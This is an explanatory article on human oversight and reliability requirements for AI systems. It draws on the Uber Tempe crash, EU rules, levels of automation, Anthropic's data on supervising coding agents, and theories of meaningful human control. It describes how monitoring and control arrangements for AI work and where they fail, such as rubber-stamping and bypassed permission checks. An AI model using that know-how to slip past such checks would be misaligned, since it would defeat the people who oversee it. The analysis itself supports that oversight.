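# Human Oversight and Technical Reliability Requirements for AI Systems, and Their Place in Sustainability Assessment

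## Why reliability and human oversight are required together

An AI system is software, sometimes built into a machine, that works out from its inputs what prediction, recommendation, decision or action to produce. Much of what such systems do is harmless, but some help to diagnose disease, rank applicants for jobs or loans, drive vehicles or pick out military targets, and an error there can destroy someone's livelihood or kill them. For these high-stakes uses, ethical guidelines and a growing number of laws call for both reliability and human oversight. Reliability means, roughly, that the system consistently does what it should under the conditions for which its makers intend it. Human oversight usually refers to arrangements that let people monitor the system and disregard, correct or stop it.

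Requirements for reliability and human oversight tend to appear in the same documents, but they call for different evidence, since reliability concerns the behaviour of a machine and oversight concerns people and their working conditions. How the two affect each other is less settled than their regular pairing suggests. Both were in place in a fatal road crash in 2018, which investigators reconstructed in unusual detail, but both failed.

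### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which was still under development. On mapped routes the software did all of the driving, while a "vehicle operator" in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency.

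The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and the video from a camera facing the operator. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the last seconds as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
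| about 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian; label: vehicle, not on the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar (ranging by laser) detects her; label: unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
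| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Label: bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; emergency; software holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
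| 0.2 | 40.5 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors were working, and the software tracked the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The fault was in how the software processed the detections. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly lost track of her steady movement towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

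Uber also limited when and how hard the software could brake. It worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so its engineers had the software wait one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether with a deceleration of at most 7 metres per second squared, increasing by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was not programmed to brake hard just to hit the pedestrian more slowly, because Uber relied on the operator to do that.

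The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but the simulation suggests that simpler automation already in the car could have prevented the death.

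The operator had looked at the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause.

The NTSB also counted Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It could check the video of its operators but seldom did, although such checks had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The operator in the crash had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB judged her long distraction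 to be a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who monitor a machine that nearly always works become less attentive.

The two safeguards therefore depended on each other. Uber's engineers could tolerate software that would not brake in the worst emergencies because a person was there to brake, and that person had been on dozens of trips where she could mostly leave the driving to the software. Using a driver as the last resort is also awkward because human error is the main safety argument for automating driving. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB said that 36,560 people were killed on US roads in 2018 and linked the large majority of the crashes directly to human error.

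### Who does what

Under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the provider is the body that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it. At Tempe, Uber was both. A hospital that buys diagnostic software from a manufacturer is only a deployer, so the people who know how the software fails and the people who have to supervise it work for different organisations. The overseer is the person responsible for carrying out human oversight, who at Tempe was the operator.

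The stakes depend more on how an AI system is used than on the technique behind it. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission, the EU's executive, compared a program that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and thought the book program could be supervised less strictly. The AI Act turns this idea into a legal category, the high-risk AI system, and applies its main safety duties to systems in that category. "High-stakes" is a looser everyday term that also covers uses outside it.

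*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) defines oversight more narrowly, distinguishing it from control partly by timing. People make design decisions before a system runs, can change what it does during operation, and afterwards can only review what it has done. Uber had people at each of these points. Its engineers set the braking rules in advance, the operator sat in the car, and staff regularly reviewed video recordings of the road to improve the software. Only the operator could have saved the pedestrian that night, but the decisions that left her as the only protection were made months earlier. Human oversight in the broad sense covers all three points, so a claim that a system "has human oversight" conveys little unless it specifies who can do what, and when.

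### The seven requirements

In EU policy the pairing of oversight with reliability goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the Commission appointed from a wide range of interested parties. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. It held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it broke this down into seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises. In shortened form they are:

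- Human agency and oversight. AI systems should help people to make informed decisions of their own, and people should oversee the systems, whether in the loop, on the loop or in command (three arrangements that differ in when a person acts).
- Technical robustness and safety. Systems should be secure and resilient, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
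- Privacy and data governance. Developers and users should protect personal data, look after the quality of data and control who has access to it.
- Transparency. People should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and should get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Systems should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to everyone, including people with disabilities.
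- Societal and environmental well-being. Systems should benefit all human beings, future generations included, and should be sustainable.
- Accountability. Somebody should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people whom it harms should have redress.

Reliability is thus one of several properties under the group's second requirement. Sustainability falls under the sixth, which does not include human oversight. An assessment that counts human intervention towards a system's sustainability must therefore either define sustainability more broadly than the sixth requirement does or draw on the first.

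The guidelines were not binding, as the European Commission acknowledged when it endorsed the seven requirements, but they were influential. After a trial period in 2019, the group turned them into a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI of July 2020. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) traces the seven requirements from there into the design of the AI Act, whose Article 14 legally requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

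### Less oversight, more testing

The group also gave a rule relating the first two requirements, and the European Commission repeated it in its endorsement. All else being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Governance here means the rules and responsibilities inside and around an organisation that determine how it builds and uses the system.

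A system needs to be more reliable when people have less chance to correct its mistakes. An automatic emergency brake acts too late for anyone to approve or correct it (1.4 seconds before impact in Volvo's simulation), so the manufacturer has to establish beforehand that it works. A program that drafts letters for a solicitor who reads every line before signing can make more mistakes without much harm, because the solicitor should catch most of them.

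But the rule is useful only if oversight and testing can substitute for each other, which requires that both protect against the same harms. Someone also has to be able to measure both, to judge how much of one would make up for a shortfall in the other, and current methods for doing so are poor. McCormack and Bendechache reviewed 63 publications on how to evaluate AI systems against the seven requirements and found well-developed, quantifiable criteria mainly for fairness. For the other six, including oversight and robustness, they could offer little more than starting points. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a duty like that of Article 14, which depends partly on whether overseers remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system's output.

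The assumption also requires that a change in either reliability or oversight leave the other unaffected. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) disputes this. It argues that people gain and keep the competence to oversee a system by doing the work themselves, and that a better system takes that work away from them, so improving the system would erode their ability to oversee it. This argument concerns skill, which fades slowly, whereas the problem in Tempe was attention, which can lapse within minutes. In both cases the quality of oversight depends on how well the system usually performs, so a developer cannot raise one and assume the other will stay the same.

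A defender of the rule could fairly reply that the group wrote about the oversight a human *can* exercise, and that one person alone at night, with no alert until the last fifth of a second and hardly anyone checking on her, could not exercise much. On this reading, the rule would have required more testing and stricter governance from Uber, which is close to what the NTSB later recommended. The reply seems right, but it makes the rule depend on telling real oversight from nominal oversight before an accident. Uber's records would not have helped with that, because the operator had completed at least three weeks of training, had no disciplinary entries and had received an award for her performance a few months earlier.

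The fatal trip was itself a test of how Uber's software behaved on the road, and the operator was there to keep the test safe. Because this kind of testing depends on oversight, a developer cannot make up for less oversight by testing more. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it strengthened both oversight and reliability. It put a second person back in the car and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and Uber's software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.

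Judging this rule therefore requires more precise definitions of oversight and reliability. "Oversight" may mean approving each decision or glancing at a screen, and a claim of reliability is meaningless without the conditions and length of time it covers. Even with exact definitions, it is unclear whether an outsider can verify either one, especially when failures are rare or oversight depends on a person staying alert at work. Lawmakers have to decide how far to require human control when it may be hard to check, an issue most disputed in the case of weapons. The same uncertainty affects sustainability assessment, the structured judgement of a system's social, environmental and economic effects, which sometimes uses human intervention as a criterion. For example, Uber's car would have met a criterion that required only that a person be able to intervene.

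## In the loop, on the loop and in command

The operator at Tempe could brake or steer at any time, but the car could keep driving without any action from her. Policy documents on AI distinguish three modes of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each output of the system takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and how to use the system at all.

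The modes differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a program proposes insulin doses for a patient. If a doctor has to approve each dose, she is in the loop, and the patient gets no dose until she does. If the pump delivers each dose unless she stops it, she is on the loop. Command concerns the program as a whole. The hospital doesn't have the program until someone decides to introduce it, and once it is running, it keeps running until someone decides otherwise. Command alone puts nobody in a position to catch an individual wrong dose, but some people can be in command while others are in or on the loop.

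Whether inaction is safe depends on the task. A diabetic who gets no insulin is in danger, as is one who gets too much. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore the more cautious choice only where waiting for approval does little harm.

Official usage varies. A non-binding guide by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, defines human-in-the-loop much as above, as intervention in every action before it happens. But it defines human-on-the-loop as intervention after the system has acted, when a person can still reverse the result. By that definition the Tempe operator was not on the loop, because her job was to prevent collisions, which are irreversible. AESIA does not particularly recommend on-the-loop oversight in this sense for high-risk systems, because harm to people's fundamental rights may be hard to undo. This is a good objection to relying on later checks, but a weaker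 one to live monitoring by a person who can stop the system in time. It is clearer to keep "on the loop" for live monitoring and to call later checks "retrospective review".

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many actions to validate. In its insulin example, a doctor validates or adjusts each proposed dose before the patient refills the pump. That works if there are hours between doses, but not for a pump that adjusts the flow every few minutes. AESIA also wants people to be in command in every case, and every system to have a way to switch it off immediately.

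### Levels of automation

Engineers have long used a finer scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, and later researchers took from their report a list of ten levels of automation. The list usually appears in a condensed form, shortened further here:

| Level | Division of work | If the person does nothing |
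|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | No action |
| 2 to 4 | The computer offers all the options, a few of them or a single suggestion | No action |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action goes ahead |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | Action goes ahead |
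| 8 to 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request or when its program calls for it | Action goes ahead |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person | Action goes ahead |

The boundary between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6, and it is easy to cross. If a benefits office sets its software to treat a proposed payment as approved when no official objects within two days, the officials have moved from in the loop to on the loop, although their screens may look the same as before. At level 7, a person is on the loop only if she can still stop the action while it is under way. From level 8 upwards, she may never learn of the action. The scale does not measure human command, since someone may have deliberately chosen to switch on a level 10 system.

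Critics object that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Anti-lock brakes are automated, yet they give the driver more control. They release and reapply the brakes faster than any driver could, so the driver can steer better.

A single level can also hide which part of a job the machine does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can automate each function to a different degree. They proposed that designers choose these degrees mainly by how they affect human performance, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

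Uber's car shows why the division is useful. In ordinary driving, the software performed all four functions and the operator was on the loop. In an emergency that exceeded the software's braking limits, the software still acquired and analysed the information, but the operator had to decide to brake hard and apply the brakes herself. Her role changed from monitoring to driving within a fraction of a second, with no alert at that moment.

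The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do. One proposed remedy was to deliberately choose an intermediate level of automation. The hope was that people who kept part of the work would understand the situation better and cope better when the automation fell short. On this view, the safest level of automation may be lower than the highest level the machine can manage. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored a range of levels in a dynamic control task.

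The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) points out that individual industries have also set their own levels. The usual scale for cars, set by the engineering society SAE International, runs from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a human could). At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. At level 4 the system drives by itself within stated limits, such as a mapped district in good weather, and has to bring the car to a low-risk stop if nobody takes over. The consequence of a driver failing to take over therefore changes most between levels 3 and 4.

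SAE levels describe what a system's makers designed it to do, so they are a poor guide to the oversight a car needs during testing. A prototype that its makers intend to drive unsupervised can count as level 4 even while a test driver has to watch it constantly.

### The draft European standard

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight to go with the AI Act. In December 2025 AESIA still expected a broader document, EN 18229-1, to cover the subject, and VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) also placed it there in February. Human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft). DIN, the German standards institute, published the English version in August 2026, with public comments due by 7 October. According to the scope statement in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, the document gives requirements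 and guidance that are not specific to any sector and is meant primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring as three categories of oversight measure. Uber had all three at Tempe, in the ordinary sense of these terms, through its video reviews, the software's alert and the operator. The categories differ in what prompts a person to get involved. Alert-triggered intervention leaves people free for other tasks, but it protects only against dangers that the system detects.

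None of the three headings refers to approval before every action. The closest item in the contents is a clause on preventing unreviewed outputs from remote biometric identification by technical means. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The clause fits Article 14 of the AI Act, which generally forbids deployers to act on such an identification until two competent people have separately verified it. The Article allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

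The draft also lists four functions through which an overseer can intervene: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. These closely follow the wording of Article 14. If a program proposes how much aid a family should receive, an official disregards the proposal by setting it aside and working out the case herself. She overrides it by replacing the program's amount with her own. If the office has already refused the family, she has to reverse the refusal. She brings the program to a safe state by stopping it and sending the waiting applications to colleagues for manual processing. This is safe only if they can process the applications before families run out of money.

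Reversal deserves particular caution because it may correct the record but leave much of the harm in place. After the official corrects a payment record, the family has still gone weeks without the money.

ISO/IEC's draft international *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) covers human control and monitoring of AI systems for organisations of all types. Its contents include risk management clauses on the reaction timeframe, on overload and conflict, and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The drafters evidently do not assume that a person can always step in.

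### Whether a person has enough time

A person on the loop can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm.

All of these times must start from the same moment, when something first goes wrong in a way the person could detect. The time to act includes the machine's response, such as the seconds a car takes to slow down after the driver brakes.

What the person can detect depends on the type of oversight. If the Tempe operator had relied on the software's alert, she would have had 0.2 seconds to act, which is too little for anyone. The NTSB thought she would probably have had enough time if she had been watching the road. The same car on the same road could therefore meet the condition under continuous monitoring but not under alert-triggered intervention.

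To establish that the condition holds, a provider would have to compare slow responses with fast accidents, and include overseers who are tired or new to the job. Average times are not enough. If overseers take 20 seconds on average and harm follows after 30, the arrangement still fails whenever somebody takes 40.

Designers can also lengthen the time to harm. Uber did this after the crash by lowering its maximum test speed. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for an hour so that someone can cancel it. In a chemical plant, a dangerous condition may take minutes or hours to develop, so operators may have time to intervene without an added delay.

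When one person oversees many decisions, the time to notice includes the time each decision waits in a queue. Suppose 4 reviewers work an 8-hour shift and the system produces 1,200 alerts. They have 4 × 8 × 60 = 1,920 minutes between them, or 1.6 minutes per alert. If breaks, handovers and record-keeping take up a quarter of the shift, this falls to 1.2 minutes. If a proper check takes 4 minutes, the team can properly check at most 480 alerts. Checking all 1,200 would take 10 reviewers working without pause.

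Uneven arrivals make this worse. At 1.6 minutes per alert, the team handles 2.5 alerts a minute, exactly the average arrival rate. If 60 arrive in ten minutes, the reviewers handle 25 and leave 35 waiting, so the last alert gets its decision about 14 minutes after it arrived. A harm that follows an alert within ten minutes would then be over before anyone had looked, even though staffing was sufficient on average. The team would not catch up later, because it has no spare capacity. The manager can hire more people or raise the alert threshold, but with a higher threshold some real problems never reach a reviewer.

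### Hard cases

A robotaxi has no driver, but its operator may employ remote assistants. In one common arrangement, a car that cannot interpret a scene, such as a lane closed for roadworks, stops and sends a request. The assistant looks at the camera images and suggests a route, which the car then drives itself. The assistant is in the loop for this decision because the car stays where it is until someone answers. For the rest of the trip there may be nobody on the loop, because one assistant serves many cars and sees each car only when it sends a request.

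Remote assistance of this kind does not help with dangers that the software fails to recognise. At Tempe the software recognised the emergency far too late for someone in an office to intervene. Stopping is not always safe either, because a stationary car can do a great deal of harm on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. A power cut that darkened a city's traffic lights could make hundreds of cars request help at once, and the assistants would face the same queue as the reviewers above.

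Grid protection has to act faster than a person can. When a short circuit occurs on a high-voltage line, protective equipment detects it and opens the circuit breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second. If an AI system took over this task, an engineer on the loop with a stop button could not react in time, and an engineer in the loop who had to approve each disconnection would respond too late to protect the equipment. People can still be in command by deciding where to install the system, setting its limits, testing it beforehand and examining each disconnection afterwards. Because live oversight cannot help here, the case for using the system has to rest on its reliability.

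A clerk who must confirm every score a program produces is formally in the loop, because no application moves forward without him. But if he confirms every score without reading the file, applicants get the same decisions as they would from the program alone, only more slowly. Asking what happens if he does nothing identifies the mode correctly, but does not show whether he reviews the files. His agreement rate does not show this either, since a careful clerk working with an excellent program would also agree nearly always. AESIA advises that systems record both the proposed action and the one the person finally takes. These records show how often the clerk disagreed, but someone has to re-examine a sample of cases to find out how often he should have disagreed.

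### How people supervise software agents

The clerk's problem recurs with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required the user to approve every file the agent wrote and every command it ran in the shell, the text interface to the operating system. The agent waited for each approval, so the user could not give it a large task and walk away.

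Many users do not keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

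Anthropic reads the two trends together as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary, which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. This reading is plausible, but interruptions are an uncertain measure of vigilance. A user who approves each step can object by refusing permission, but one who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore increase somewhat with the change of settings even if people objected no more often. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Perhaps few of these concerned safety. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

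Anthropic examined 998,481 tool uses by agents its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 73 percent had a human "in the loop in some way", a looser standard than approval before each action. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 percent) than in the simplest ones (87 percent), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic used its own model to make these classifications, and the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring for retrospective review, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

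Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures for Claude Code. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. But when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. Anthropic suspects that many people approve single commands by reflex, though most commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that users are more likely to make a real decision when a request comes at a point where they have something to decide.

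In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with "auto mode" by default on several of its subscription plans. In this mode a separate automated check allows or blocks actions, and the agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the user does nothing, most actions now take effect. The user is on the loop while she watches, and in the loop again once the blocks reach either limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A single agent can thus combine modes, with approval reserved for the actions hardest to undo.

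Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require human approval of every action, which in its view would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its evidence on experienced users comes from its own product, in a field where people can usually test the output before releasing it. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower or look different where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. Its data do support the narrower claim that requiring permission for each step does not ensure that anyone considers each step.

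Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests for confirmation wear people down, but he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's security claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That decision belongs to the people in command, who can make it before the agent starts, and the restriction protects them even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

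## What makes human control meaningful

"Meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, means that outcomes respond to human reasons and someone can fairly be held responsible for them. A person can be on the loop, with a working stop button, and still lack this kind of control. Suppose an operator's job is to press the button whenever a light comes on, but she doesn't know what triggers the light or what the machine would do if she waited. The machine stops when she presses the button, but it would stop just as well if the light were wired directly to the button.

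*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes several ways a person can be present in a process without controlling it. She may influence part of the process, but not the part that matters most morally. She may have too little information or too few options. She may have a large influence but misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to respond as the situation demands. A law can still name her as responsible, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so convicting her would be unfair and a prosecution might well fail.

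### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may recognise a strong reason to help but stay indoors because of his phobia. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the theory's two conditions into requirements on the machine together with the people and institutions around it.

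The first requirement is tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. It is a claim about what would happen if things were different:

- If a relevant fact were different, the system would register the difference.
- If the relevant people's reasons were different, the system would behave differently.

A good record does not prove that a system tracks the relevant human reasons. In one example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Its answers were right, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Uber's software in the Tempe crash failed at tracking more directly, because it would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, which any driver has reason to do.

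The definition leaves open whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, the designers' or the legislators'. For example, a self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if its passenger is in a hurry. So two people can agree on how a system behaves and still disagree about whether it satisfies tracking. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what he wants, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is plainly guilty.

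The second requirement, tracing, means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person involved in its design or use who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

The idea of tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he decided to drink. With complex machines, responsibility often traces back to someone other than the operator. A pilot should check beforehand that the collision avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. The designers therefore have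 a duty not to make the check impossible or needlessly hard.

The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will deal with them, and commanders who know they are responsible but overestimate the weapon. No one in this example meets the condition, even though everyone means well. The Uber crash in Tempe looks similar, since the engineers relied on the car's operator and she probably trusted the car too much.

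People can meet both requirements without watching the system live. They can secure tracking in advance by limiting where the system operates. For example, if a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, the authorities can give it a separate lane. Automatic grid protection can also be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right facts and someone who understands it accepts responsibility for it.

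### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing give designers a goal but little guidance on how to reach it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), written by a group from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design, sets out four properties that a system should have. It applies them to a self-driving car and to a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

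- **A moral operating domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Designers should also specify where a system *ought* to operate and which moral reasons apply there. For the hiring program these might include reducing discrimination and letting applicants decide how to present themselves, which may conflict.
- **Compatible representations.** The people and the system need matching models of the task and of each other's abilities. It is dangerous if a driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. In hiring, "teamwork" has to mean the same to the employer, the applicant and the program.
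- **Ability and authority.** People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. In short, ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.
- **Links between human decisions and the system's actions.** People who make morally important decisions should know at the time that they are answerable for them (the forward link). From any outcome, it should be easy to find the human decisions that led to it (the backward link).

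The third property explains why final authority can be worthless. A driver may have the right to take over at any time but little ability to do so if the car alerts her at the last second. The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as its proposers acknowledge, because it requires organisations to log and report design and policy decisions. The backward link was fairly strong at Tempe, since the NTSB could identify the choices behind the crash. It is less clear how far the people who made those choices felt answerable for them at the time.

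According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that entirely lacks any one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee such control. They also warn that meaningful human control does not by itself secure human rights or environmental sustainability, since people can deliberately design and use a system unethically.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

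Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They ask what an overseer needs to do that, and arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that nobody considers.
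- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the system, the risk and her options to tell when to intervene and how.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may be unable to. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, the fault lies with the job.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

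The first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Competence is not a separate condition because it contributes to the others.

Both accounts draw on Fischer and Ravizza, from whom Sterz and colleagues take their notion of self-control. Both require knowledge as well as influence, and both treat a responsible person as a safeguard who can act before harm occurs. But tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions, while Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to an individual in a particular job. The commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack satisfies tracking and tracing, but his bad intentions mean he is not an effective overseer under Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

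Four cases from an imaginary benefits office, where a program calculates how much aid each family receives, show what follows from each account.

| Case | Tracking and tracing | Conditions for an effective overseer |
|---|---|---|
| An official confirms every amount without opening the file | He adds nothing. The system passes only if it tracks the relevant reasons without him and somebody else satisfies tracing | Has causal power; lacks epistemic access, and perhaps self-control or fitting intentions |
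| An expert spots errors but may not change any amount | The system ignores her reasons. Tracing fails unless someone who accepts responsibility also understands the program | Has epistemic access; lacks causal power |
| A supervisor may change any amount but sees only the program's figure | She cannot supply the understanding that tracing needs, and her changes may make tracking worse | Has causal power; lacks epistemic access |
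| A well-tested program applies the yearly inflation increase overnight, with nobody watching | Can satisfy both | Nobody to assess |

The remedy for rubber-stamping depends on why the official doesn't read the files. If he has forty seconds for each one, he needs more time. If months without a visible error have made him careless, the office could vary his work or include known errors for him to find. His employer may also be discouraging him from overriding the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report for every override may avoid overriding if they doubt they can explain why.

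The expert's knowledge is useful only if someone with authority acts on her warnings. Giving her a screen but no authority may also weaken her own sense of responsibility, which tracing relies on. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and less causally connected to a drone crash.

The accounts differ less on the overnight program than the table suggests. Sterz and colleagues count reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's parameters as oversight. An official who checks a sample of the new payments the next morning and can correct them before they go out is therefore an overseer, and the four conditions apply to her. If nobody ever checks, the program has no human oversight in their sense, however well designed it is. It could still count as controlled under tracking and tracing,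 so a regulator who wants a person to review the system has to require that separately.

### Whether anyone can check the conditions

Critics have said that meaningful human control is poorly defined and gives engineers little guidance. The four conditions are open to the same criticism because they depend on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who checks a university's admissions software may only need the power to disregard its recommendation and report problems. This is a good reason to keep a general definition flexible, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether a particular office passes.

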